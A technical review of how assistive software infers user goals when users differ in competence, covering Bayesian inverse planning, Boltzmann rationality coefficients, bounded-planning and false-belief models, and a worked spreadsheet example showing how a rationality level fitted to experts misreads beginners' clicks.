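# Inferring what a user is trying to do when users differ widely in competence

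## The problem: an unusual goal or an ordinary mistake

Intent inference means working out what outcome a person wants from what they do or type. Software that helps people has to do this all the time, because its input is clicks, keystrokes and sentences, not the goals behind them. This is hard mainly because people don't always do what best serves their goals, and some make mistakes far more often than others.

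A spreadsheet user clicks "Delete row". The row disappears and the rows below it move up. The user may have wanted this, or may have wanted only to clear the figures and keep an empty row for next month's, which requires a different command. The click is the same in both cases. A pop-up offering to restore the row would annoy a user who meant to delete it, but without one, a mistake may leave a damaged table that nobody notices for weeks. Which goal is more likely depends partly on how common each one is and partly on how well this user knows the program.

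Intent here means the outcome the user wants, not what the user did or literally asked for. Psychologists have long studied the gap between the two. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the place she was always heading for, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They call the observer's way of choosing among these explanations inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goals would have made a planner act as the person did.

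### Four sources of a wrong action

If the click was a mistake, the kind of mistake still matters. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes in goals, plans and actions. False beliefs are a fourth source of mistakes, but the paper's formal model leaves them out.

A momentarily confused goal is one that a person briefly mistakes for a similar goal they really have. For example, someone spelling "fiery" with lettered blocks briefly has "firey" in mind and builds that instead. A planning error is an intended action that serves the goal badly because the person did not think far enough ahead, such as leaving the house without keys and getting locked out. A false belief is a mistaken idea of how the task or tool works, which makes a wrong action look right. People who turn a thermostat up to its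 maximum are acting sensibly given their false belief that this will warm the room faster. An execution error is an action that differs from the one the person intended, such as dropping a cup.

All four kinds of mistake can lead a user to click "Delete row". A user who has just removed several unwanted rows may briefly mistake a row they need for another unwanted one (confused goal). Another wants to remove the row but doesn't think of the formula on the next sheet that depends on it (planning error). A third thinks the command empties the cells but keeps the row (false belief). A fourth aims for "Clear contents" and hits the neighbouring menu item (execution error). The user who misclicked will probably notice at once, but the one with the false belief has no reason to suspect a mistake and will repeat it.

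Context sometimes helps distinguish a mistaken action from a mistaken plan. Alanqary and colleagues describe a person who leaves home and then turns back for their keys. If the person turns back after one step, an observer might call it a mistaken action. If they get all the way to the bus stop first, a mistaken plan is more plausible. The model assumes that the observer and the person share the same picture of the environment, so it excludes false beliefs. That is reasonable enough for mazes and toy blocks, but it is a larger omission for software, where a beginner's trouble is often a wrong idea of what a command does.

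### Where competence enters the calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh an unusual goal against an ordinary mistake:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the action. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, multiplied by the probability of the goal before the action. An observer computes this product for every candidate goal, then scales the results to add up to one. Baker and colleagues also make both terms on the right depend on the environment, since a wall or a locked door changes what a sensible person would do.

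P(goal) is a matter of what people tend to want. P(action | goal) is a matter of how people behave once they want it, and nobody can fill in that term without assuming something about competence. The spreadsheet case shows this most clearly as a ratio of the two candidate goals, having the row removed and having its contents cleared:

P(remove | click) / P(clear | click) = [P(click | remove) / P(click | clear)] × [P(remove) / P(clear)]

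A flawless user who wanted the contents cleared would never click "Delete row", so P(click | clear) is zero and the observer can be certain of the goal after a click. For a user who picks commands at random, the two click probabilities are equal, the first bracket is one, and the observer learns nothing from the click. Real users fall somewhere between. The same click is therefore much stronger evidence from an expert than from a beginner, and an observer who overrates a user's skill will infer too much from that user's actions.

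### Boltzmann rationality

A formula or program that supplies P(action | goal) is a rationality model. The usual choice is to treat the user as Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × V(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × V(a, goal))

V(action, goal) measures how well the action serves the goal, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action *a* available to the user. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the user picks better actions. At β = 0, every exponential equals one, so all actions are equally likely whatever the goal. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches one. At values in between, the user usually does well, and bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones.

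In the two-command case, suppose the right command beats the wrong one by the same margin, Δ, under either goal. The first bracket in the ratio above is then exactly exp(βΔ). Doubling β, which is an assumption about the person, therefore squares the weight of the evidence from the same click.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula by deriving it for a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices fall on average within a set distance of the best available. Of all the distributions that fit that description, the Boltzmann distribution has maximum entropy, so it assumes the least extra structure. A larger distance gives a lower β. The paper also shows that the formula can describe a demonstration, a choice between two options, a push on a robot's arm or the use of its off switch, since each is a choice from some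 set of alternatives. As β approaches infinity, the probabilities become hard constraints that rule out every goal under which some alternative would have been better.

According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits direct routes to a goal very well and meandering ones very badly, while a low β fits most routes tolerably but none closely. In the simplest version of their model, where a person has one goal and keeps it, only a low β can explain the woman who turned and ran. Richer versions can explain her turn by a change of goal or an errand on the way, so unexpected movement need not count as noise. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated figures move through mazes and rated which of three marked objects each figure was heading for. The version in which goals could change matched those ratings best.

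β on its own has nowhere else to put anything. It lumps all four sources of error together, and it handles false beliefs worst. At any positive β the better action is always more probable than the worse one, yet a user who is sure that "Delete row" empties the cells will pick the worse one nearly every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models on general grounds, and Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, offer one in which people differ in how far ahead they plan. The simple formula remains the standard all the same. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual methods for learning what people want from their feedback, including the preference ratings that developers use to train language models, treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness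 of that feedback.

### Competent at what?

Competence is how reliably a user turns a goal into actions that achieve it, in a given task and with a given tool. It depends on the task and tool because it combines at least three abilities: skill in the subject, skill with the tool, and skill in dealing with an AI assistant. An accountant with thirty years of experience can get lost in a new program's menus, and a teenager who knows every keyboard shortcut may not know what a balance sheet is for.

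These abilities affect different parts of Bayes' rule. Knowing that the user is an accountant mostly changes P(goal), because she is unlikely to want an entry to disappear from the books without a trace. It changes P(click | goal) much less, because that depends on whether she has learned this program's commands. If she types a request to an assistant instead of clicking, the observer has to estimate P(message | goal), which depends on how well she can describe what she wants to a machine. An observer who labels her an expert and raises β for all her actions will give her stray clicks far too much weight as evidence of her goal.

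There is good evidence that a person's own ability can be separated from the assistant's contribution. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without help from a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated each person's ability from the answers, allowing for the difficulty of the questions, and found that ability alone and ability with the AI were two distinct traits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives the margin in favor of two traits as 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, on a measure of how well a statistical model predicts new answers. The traits are still related, since the people who were best on their own also did best overall with the AI. But skill at inferring what others know and adapting to it predicted success only with the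 AI. Both language models are old, so the size of the gains (29 percentage points with GPT-4o, 23 with Llama) may not carry over to current ones. The split between the two abilities seems more likely to last, since it concerns the people.

### How early people manage it

Children start inferring goals from failed actions before they can say much. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five unfamiliar toys. One group watched an adult complete an act with each toy, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another group saw the adult try and fail three times, with a hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell or a stick missing its button, but without any words or facial expressions that signaled failure. A control group saw the adult handle the toys without attempting the act, and another saw no demonstration. The children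 who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it completed, and 10 and 12 of 50 for the two control groups. In a second experiment, with sixty other children, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing a person fail to do so, compared with 10% after seeing a mechanical device make the same slipping movements.

Researchers dispute whether the children were reading intentions. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated the first experiment with forty slightly older infants and added a group who saw each toy before and after the act while a screen hid the act itself. These infants saw no attempt to interpret, yet they produced the target act in 48% of trials, close to the 54% for infants who watched failed attempts. Perhaps the children were learning what the toys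 could do rather than what the adult intended. But the test was weak, with only ten infants per group, and the 48% also did not differ reliably from the controls' 25%. Meltzoff's mechanical device is also some evidence against this explanation, because infants who watched it make the same movements produced the target act much less often, though it was tested with only one toy.

Helping is closer to what an assistant does, and the controls here are more informative. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months with an adult who ran into trouble in ten different tasks. Each task had a control version in which much the same thing happened on purpose. The adult either dropped a marker and reached for it in vain, or threw it on the floor. A book either slid off the stack he was building, or he laid it beside the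 stack. In one task he groped for a spoon through a small hole because he didn't know about a flap in the side of the box, so his problem was missing knowledge rather than a slip of the hand. In six of the ten tasks, the infants helped reliably more often when there was a real problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. In 84% of cases they helped within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or spoken. Three young chimpanzees helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something. Later experiments, reviewed in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, found the same early helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at somewhat different rates.

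The infants had advantages that a spreadsheet assistant lacks. They could see effort and a reaching arm, and in Meltzoff's study they saw three tries in a row. They were also watching an ordinary adult fail at a simple task, so they had little need to judge how competent he was.

Even adults are better at inferring a goal than at identifying a mistake. Alanqary and colleagues had people guess the goals of animated figures that sometimes blundered, then asked about the last two animations each person had seen. When a figure had made a mistake, 81% of participants noticed in a maze task and 70% in a block-stacking task. They had guessed the goals well, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that an observer can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake that got in its way.

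## Choosing a model of how users go wrong

People can often infer the goal behind a mistake without a theory of mistakes, but the builder of an assistant has to choose one. P(action | goal) needs a formula, and every formula makes some errors likely and others nearly impossible. If a user makes an error that the formula treats as nearly impossible, Bayes' rule shifts probability from the user's actual goal to some other goal.

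The puzzle game Doors, Keys & Gems shows how much the choice of model matters. The player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of which lie behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a player who uses one carelessly may never reach the gem they came for. Similarly, a software user who deletes a column of prices and saves the file can no longer compute the totals they wanted.

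### Boltzmann noise

The Boltzmann formula assumes that serious errors are rare and that errors are independent of one another. Both assumptions fit errors that come from unsteady hand movements. The formula has only one parameter to set, and it is a sensible choice for short tasks in which the user can immediately undo any wrong move.

The formula fails on dead ends because V(action, goal), the value of an action, depends on everything that could follow from it, so computing it means solving the whole maze. In effect, the formula describes someone who has worked out every route in advance and then moves a little erratically. Such a person might take a step in the wrong direction, but they would hardly ever waste a key they needed, because they would have foreseen the dead end. Even if locking the gem away counts as no worse than a detour of 100 steps, and β is only 0.125, the formula makes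 that move about 270,000 times less likely than the best one. If the loss counts as infinite, the probability is zero.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people an animation of this failure. The figure is after the red gem, which is behind two doors. At the eighth step it uses a key on the first door instead of collecting two other keys, and then gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, human observers concluded that the figure wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get it. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of the red gem fell at that step and the probability of the yellow gem rose, because the yellow gem was now the only one the figure could reach without a key.

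The researchers tried six values of β between 0.125 and 4. The lowest, 0.125, matched the human observers best in this game, while 2 did best in a block-stacking game. A sixteenfold difference between two simple games suggests that β was compensating for a poor description of the mistakes rather than measuring anything stable about the players.

### Planning that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the randomness into the planning instead of the action. Their simulated player works like this:

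1. The player has one goal from a known list.
2. Before planning, the player gets a random search budget, which is the largest number of situations they will consider before they act. After each situation they carry on with probability q, and the search ends once they have failed to carry on r times. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, that allows about 38 situations on average. With q = 0.8 it allows about 8.
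3. The player looks for a route with a noisy form of A*, a standard search method. A* scores each situation s as f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c is the cost of getting there and h is a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal g. Ordinary A* always examines the lowest score next. The noisy form picks the next situation with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), so a higher γ makes the search more haphazard.
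4. When the budget runs out, the player follows the route to the last situation they examined, without thinking further.
5. When that route ends, or something unexpected happens, the player draws a new budget and plans again from there.

This player can plausibly put the gem they want out of reach. The rough estimate h might count squares to the gem and ignore the doors, so opening the nearest door looks like progress. A player with a small budget then stops searching before discovering that they will run out of keys. None of these steps is very improbable under the model, so an observer who uses it can still believe that the player wants that gem.

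To compute the exact probability of each goal, the observer would have to sum over every plan the player might have had in mind. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the researchers' algorithm, approximates this sum with a set of guesses called particles, each of which pairs a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability of what the observer saw. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones and copies strong ones. It can also revise a guess by switching to a goal near the player's current position or by replanning from about the point where the guessed path diverged from the real one. The main tests used ten particles per goal and did not use these revisions.

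The baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here means working out a Boltzmann player for every goal and then applying Bayes' rule. One version sampled the possible situations at random. An "oracle" version was given the complete paths beforehand and concentrated on the situations in them. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through the path, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

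| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (deliver a passenger) | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words (spell a word) | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection (attack servers) | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

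The ordinary baseline's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than blind guessing, but its calculations had not converged in those large tasks, so the scores are little evidence of whether its theory of mistakes is wrong. The oracle is a fairer test of that theory, although no real assistant could see the path beforehand. At this late stage, the oracle beat SIPS in all four tasks. Earlier in the keys game, after a quarter of the path, SIPS led by 74% to 44%. But the test favoured SIPS, because the simulated players who made mistakes followed the same planning model that SIPS assumes. The clearest result in the table is that SIPS makes the calculation feasible in large tasks.

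The better evidence for the theory comes from a pilot study in which eight people guessed the goals behind ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the participants' guesses, compared with 0.51 for the oracle's. On one path, the agent picks up a key and then turns back for a second one, which it would need only for the blue gem. The participants' guesses and SIPS's estimate both switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann model's estimate remained yellow because the model treats undoing recent moves as ordinary noise.

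The parameter q is one way to express competence, much like planning depth in Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budgets. SIPS loses accuracy when it assumes too high a value for q. When it assumed 0.95 and the simulated players had 0.8, it ranked the true goal first in 53% of keys problems, down from 73% with the right value, and in 70% of block-word problems, down from 87%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a more erratic player's moves reveal less about the goal. On paths from five real people, it scored 79% on keys problems and 73% on block-word problems.

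Limited planning is the natural choice when the consequences of an action show up several steps later and the designer can write down the rules of the tool, as with a booking system or a build script. A drawing program doesn't meet these conditions because its users could have endless possible goals.

### Slips, bad plans and confused goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' player always carries out the next step of the plan, so there is no place in the model for a dropped block or a wrong click. Alanqary and colleagues kept the planning model and added errors above and below it:

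- **Goals.** At every step there is a small probability, ε_g, that the goal in the player's mind changes. A correct goal becomes a similar wrong one, and a wrong one goes back to the original. In Block Words, the wrong goal is the right word with its letters in a random order.
- **Plans.** The player plans with a random budget and noisy search, exactly as before.
- **Actions.** With probability ε_a, the player does something other than the planned action, picked at random from what is possible at that moment.

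An observer then uses SIPS to infer the original goal.

The first experiment used the keys game. The researchers recruited 20 people online and analysed the answers of 18. Each watched 16 animations, which showed perfect play, plans that locked the gem away for good, false steps that the figure soon corrected, or short-sighted plans that forced it to go back for a key. The animations paused at chosen points, and people marked the gem or gems they thought the figure was most likely after. The researchers left out the part of the model that covers confused goals, because goals in this game are too simple to confuse. The model's estimates correlated with the average human answer at 0.87, and it beat the alternatives on both kinds of planning mistake.

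The Block Words experiment had 32 participants, 27 of whom were included in the analysis. Each saw ten of 16 animations in which a figure stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The correlation was 0.86. In one animation the figure spells "paer" before correcting itself, and people recognised "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

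Simpler models sometimes did better. On pure action slips in the keys game, two models that allowed only random actions matched people slightly more closely than the full model did. In Block Words, other models were slightly ahead of the full model on both planning mistakes and action mistakes, and the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on bad plans. The researchers think this is because those plans took only one or two moves to correct, so they looked like slips. If a tool has a good undo command and its users rarely get far into a mistaken plan, the full model's added complexity may not be worthwhile.

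Leaving out an error that users do make can raise the fitted rate of random actions. In the full block-word model, the best-fitting rate was 5%. Removing either goal confusion or limited planning raised it to 20%, the highest rate the researchers tried. A designer who looked only at that number would conclude that the users were clumsy.

All these correlations are with observers' judgements of animated mistakes that the researchers designed. The experiments therefore show that the three-level model resembles the way people interpret mistakes. Finding out whether real users make mistakes in these proportions requires recordings of real users.

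### False beliefs

In every model so far, the player has an accurate picture of the task. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) drops that assumption. Each of its hypotheses specifies what a person likes, what they believe, how noisy their choices are, and how heavily they discount the future. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the discounting. This makes nearby treats tempting, and the model distinguishes people who foresee the temptation from people who don't.

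In their main example, someone looking for lunch takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. They may have been avoiding the shorter route because it passes a donut store, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model has to infer the belief and the preference together. The detour suggests that the person likes noodles a great deal if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

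When 71 people wrote explanations for two such walks, most of the explanations fell into categories the model could represent, and the model's three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk matched theirs. In a less convincing test, the walker chose the donut store twice and the cafe once, and the model gave a 59% probability that the walker really preferred the cafe. Of 50 people, 54% also thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to be strong evidence for the model.

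A closed shop is a single wrong fact. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, devised a way to infer a more general kind of false belief, about what a tool's controls do. Their user follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, but in an imagined world that determines the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ ~ T of [R(s, a, s′) + λV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

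Q is the value the user expects from action a in situation s. R is the reward, which encodes the goal, and λ discounts later rewards. T is the user's belief about where each action leads. Most earlier methods set T to the system's real behaviour and solved for R. Reddy and colleagues first gave people tasks with known goals and solved for T, choosing the beliefs that made the recorded actions most probable. They could then use those beliefs to infer the same people's goals in new tasks.

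One task isn't enough, because any behavior on it could be explained by assuming the user believes that every button leads straight to the target. The researchers therefore used many tasks. They also tried restricting T so that the user can only expect an action to do what another action really does, as when a person has mixed up two buttons.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed constantly and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. Their play best fit the belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. In the assisted version, the software worked out where the player expected each command to take the craft, then fired whichever engines would actually take it there. Players landed far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions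 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Two things complicate this result. The assisted craft flew 30% slower on average, which could make landing easier whatever the player believed. And as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, someone who understands the physics perfectly may still plan with a simplified version because the real physics is too much to compute. They would act just like someone with a false belief, so what the method labels a false belief could equally be a limit on planning. The distinction hardly matters for steering a spacecraft, but it matters a lot if the assistant is meant to explain something to the user.

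To help each player, the researchers used beliefs inferred from recordings of earlier players. When they repeated the calculation with the player's own recordings, they inferred the same beliefs. At least in this game, beginners shared one misconception, so an assistant could account for it before a new user made any mistakes.

Reddy and colleagues' continuous models of belief had at most seven parameters. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, instead use a written description of the task, which lists the objects involved and what each action requires and does. One neural network predicts which parts of the description the user has wrong, and a second writes out the user's version of those parts. They trained the system on simulated users with one misconception each, but it could also identify two or three at once. In a study with 20 people, its advice corrected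 90% of their misconceptions. However, the system needs a correct description of the task from the start, and it assumes that people act rationally on whatever they believe, so it would mistake a slip of the hand for a misconception.

A model of false beliefs is the right choice when users are new to a tool and make the same wrong move without hesitation. Unlike the other models, it requires recordings of people pursuing goals that the designer already knows.

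### Mistakes that repeat

Some repeated mistakes come from habit rather than a false belief. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. On the fifth day, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence, because under that model earlier choices make no difference to the next one once the goal and the present situation are known.

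Their remedy is to apply the Boltzmann formula to policies instead of actions. A policy, π, is a complete rule for what a person does in every situation, and

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the average total reward that the rule earns. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and sticks to it. Every action the observer sees rules out some policies and favours others, so after four days on route A the model predicts a fifth.

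Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tried, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. The policy version predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate a separate set of human recordings, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. It also produced better partners for a simulated human. Partners that could remember the human's earlier moves did about as well as those that couldn't, so that improvement probably didn't come from learning individual habits.

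The result has a major limitation for inferring intent, because the researchers told the model the goal and left inferring goals to future work. If the observer doesn't know the goal, four walks along route A could reflect either habit or a liking for the park on the way. The researchers also note that their model, like the ordinary one, assumes people are close to optimal most of the time and may do poorly with anyone who is not. It is therefore a good choice for experienced users with quirks but a doubtful one for beginners, whose repeated errors often look more like the mal-rules of tutoring research.

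Beginners also change, but Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that earlier models of suboptimal people, including Evans's and Laidlaw's, assume a fixed way of acting. They show that if an observer assumes only that an improving person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, it can end up with nearly the best action by copying the person's latest choice. But no method can guarantee to discover how much the person values the alternatives, however long it watches. With the stronger assumption that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally and their estimates of each option converge on the truth, the observer can recover these values from how often the person makes each choice.

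### Language models as a source of hypotheses

The classic models need someone to list the possible goals or beliefs in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work, since there is no limit to the goals people might have. Researchers have recently used language models to write the list.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what a person might prefer, then estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, using a separate call for each one. In ROTE, the system described in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short Python programs that might reproduce the person's behaviour. A particle method like the one in SIPS then weights the programs by how well they predict the recorded actions. The programs replace the planner,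 so they can describe routines that no planner would produce, such as always checking the same cupboard first.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) keeps the planner in a robot that learns a task from one to three human demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes candidate intentions as programs, and the planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the intention. The scoring uses separate rationality coefficients for the choice of strategy and its execution, so clumsy execution need not count as evidence of a bad plan. The robot's success rate was higher than that of systems that planned with a vision-language model but lacked this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three. But the scoring gives zero probability to any intention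 that the demonstration failed to achieve. If a person locked away the gem they wanted, this method would also rule out their true goal.

A language model can also do the whole inference in one step, with mixed results. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by giving them a task description, a list of candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. GPT-4o barely improved with more evidence, finding the true goal 44% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them. GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%, and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to 97%. A conventional method, which counts the steps that any plan for a goal must include, went from 45% to 99%. The 67% overstates how well GPT-OSS identified the goal, because it named almost five goals as joint favourites on average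 and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among them. They also left mistaken actions out of the test, so the results don't show how these models treat an error.

Typed requests are closer to what language-model assistants deal with every day. For example, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it, when the package is installed but the program is running in the wrong Python environment. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined real exchanges between users and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The researchers then built 390 test cases in which the user's request depends on a wrong or outdated belief. Telling a model to infer the user's belief and background, and to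 use both in its solution, generally improved the solutions. The largest average gains were 13 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models seem able to spot some false beliefs that they miss when unprompted. But every case contained a false belief, so the test can't measure how often the same instruction would make an assistant second-guess a user who was right.

### What a richer model costs

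One drawback is the amount of computation required. SIPS took 28 seconds per step with 20 possible goals, on 2020 software, which is too long to wait after a click. Zandonati and colleagues needed graphics processors to run large batches of simulated movements for every candidate intention. Laidlaw and Dragan had to train a neural network to represent the range of policies and, for their most accurate predictions, a second one on thousands of simulated games. Much of this computation can happen before the user arrives, but only if the tool and the likely goals of its users are known by then.

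Better hardware helps less with ambiguity, because each kind of error added to the model is another possible explanation for the same behaviour. Suppose a spreadsheet user clicks "Delete row" when most people would clear the contents. Say that slips happen 5% of the time, and that 2% of users wrongly think the command empties the cells. After one click, a slip is about two and a half times as likely as the false belief. After three in a row, the false belief is about 160 times as likely, because three independent slips in a row are rare. So a model that includes both errors can use repetition to distinguish them, which the Boltzmann formula cannot do. But a user who wants the rows gone would also click three times, so repetition does not change the relative odds of the false belief and the unusual goal.

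Reddy and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulation with scrambled controls. Their method first learned users' beliefs from tasks with known goals, and then used those beliefs to infer goals in new tasks. A method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this result to a 2017 analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann of how hard it is to infer both a person's rationality and their preferences from behaviour alone. For a spreadsheet assistant, the equivalent of a known task might be a tutorial exercise, or a time when the user undoes a command and immediately tries another. A user who restores a deleted row and then clears its cells has shown both what they wanted and what they thought the first command would do.

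## What happens when the model was fitted to skilled people

If the developers of a spreadsheet assistant choose the Boltzmann formula, fit β to recordings of experienced users, and then release the assistant to everyone, it can misinterpret a beginner's clicks.

### One click and two values of β

A user clicks "Delete row". Most people at this point want to clear the cells, so before the click the assistant gives clearing a probability of 0.8 and deleting 0.2. These starting probabilities are the prior. Under either goal, the right command is worth 2 to the user and the wrong one 0. The experienced users' recordings gave β = 2, and the assistant reasons as follows:

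1. The exponentials are exp(2 × 2) = 54.6 for the right command and exp(2 × 0) = 1 for the wrong one. A user therefore picks the right command with probability 54.6 / 55.6 = 0.982 and the wrong one with probability 0.018.
2. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.196 for a user who wanted the row deleted, and 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.014 for one who wanted the cells cleared.
3. Scaling these to add up to one gives 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.014) = 0.93. The assistant is 93% sure that the user wanted the row deleted.

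Now suppose the user is a beginner whose β is really 0.25. The exponentials are exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(0) = 1, so this user picks the right command with probability 0.622 and the wrong one with probability 0.378. The products are 0.2 × 0.622 = 0.124 and 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.302. The probability that the user wanted the row deleted is therefore 0.124 / 0.426 = 0.29, so the click was probably a mistake.

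The two readings are equally likely at a β of about 0.69, where a user picks the right command four times out of five. The prior is four to one against deletion, so the click outweighs it only if users are right more than four times as often as they are wrong.

An assistant that assumes β = 2 always guesses that the user wants what they clicked. An assistant that assumes β = 0.25 always guesses that the user wants the cells cleared, because no single click is strong enough evidence to change that guess. The table shows how many wrong guesses each assistant would make for 1,000 users with these goals.

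| β the assistant assumes | Wrong guesses about beginners (β = 0.25) | Wrong guesses about experienced users (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 378 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 200 |

If the assistant ignored beginners' clicks altogether, it would make 200 wrong guesses. It makes more than that with the model fitted to skilled users, and no fewer with the correct β. Knowing that the user is a beginner helps the assistant only by stopping it from trusting a single click.

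### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured what a wrong β costs and whether a short fitting session can prevent it. Their task was a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours. Each colour had a value, and the software had to infer the four values from one of three kinds of response:

- **Demonstrations.** The person steers a marker across the grid, and each step is a Boltzmann choice among the possible moves.
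- **Comparisons.** The person sees two finished routes and makes a Boltzmann choice between them, based on each route's total value.
- **Emergency stops.** The person sees a planned route and makes a Boltzmann choice of the step at which to halt it, based on the value collected by then.

To fit β, the researchers gave a simulated person four tasks with known colour values and collected five responses to each. They chose the β that made those responses most probable. Then they collected five responses about unknown values and inferred those values three times, using the fitted β, the true β, and β = 1, a common default in earlier work. They scored each result by regret, which is 0 if the inferred values lead to a route as good as the best one and 1 if they lead to a route no better than random moves.

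The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average and led to nearly the same regret as the true β. The default did much worse when the simulated person was very erratic.

Fitting also helped with some people whom no value of β describes correctly. One simulated person was both short-sighted and inclined to judge a route by its best moment. Regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew the exact biases. But fitting did nothing for simulated optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Treating this false belief as extra noise did not reveal what they wanted.

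Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then did the task with colour values shown on the screen. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of values. The researchers tested each set with a β fitted to the other four. The fitted β beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), which were deliberately hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. It made no reliable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered at their own pace and almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the software could choose which kind of response to request (p = 0.0001).

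The results come from 35 trials by only seven people, and the study varied the difficulty of the interface rather than the skill of the participants. It shows that a model can need different values of β for the same person using different kinds of input, but it is only indirect evidence about how a model fitted to experts would treat beginners.

### Is it safer to underrate people?

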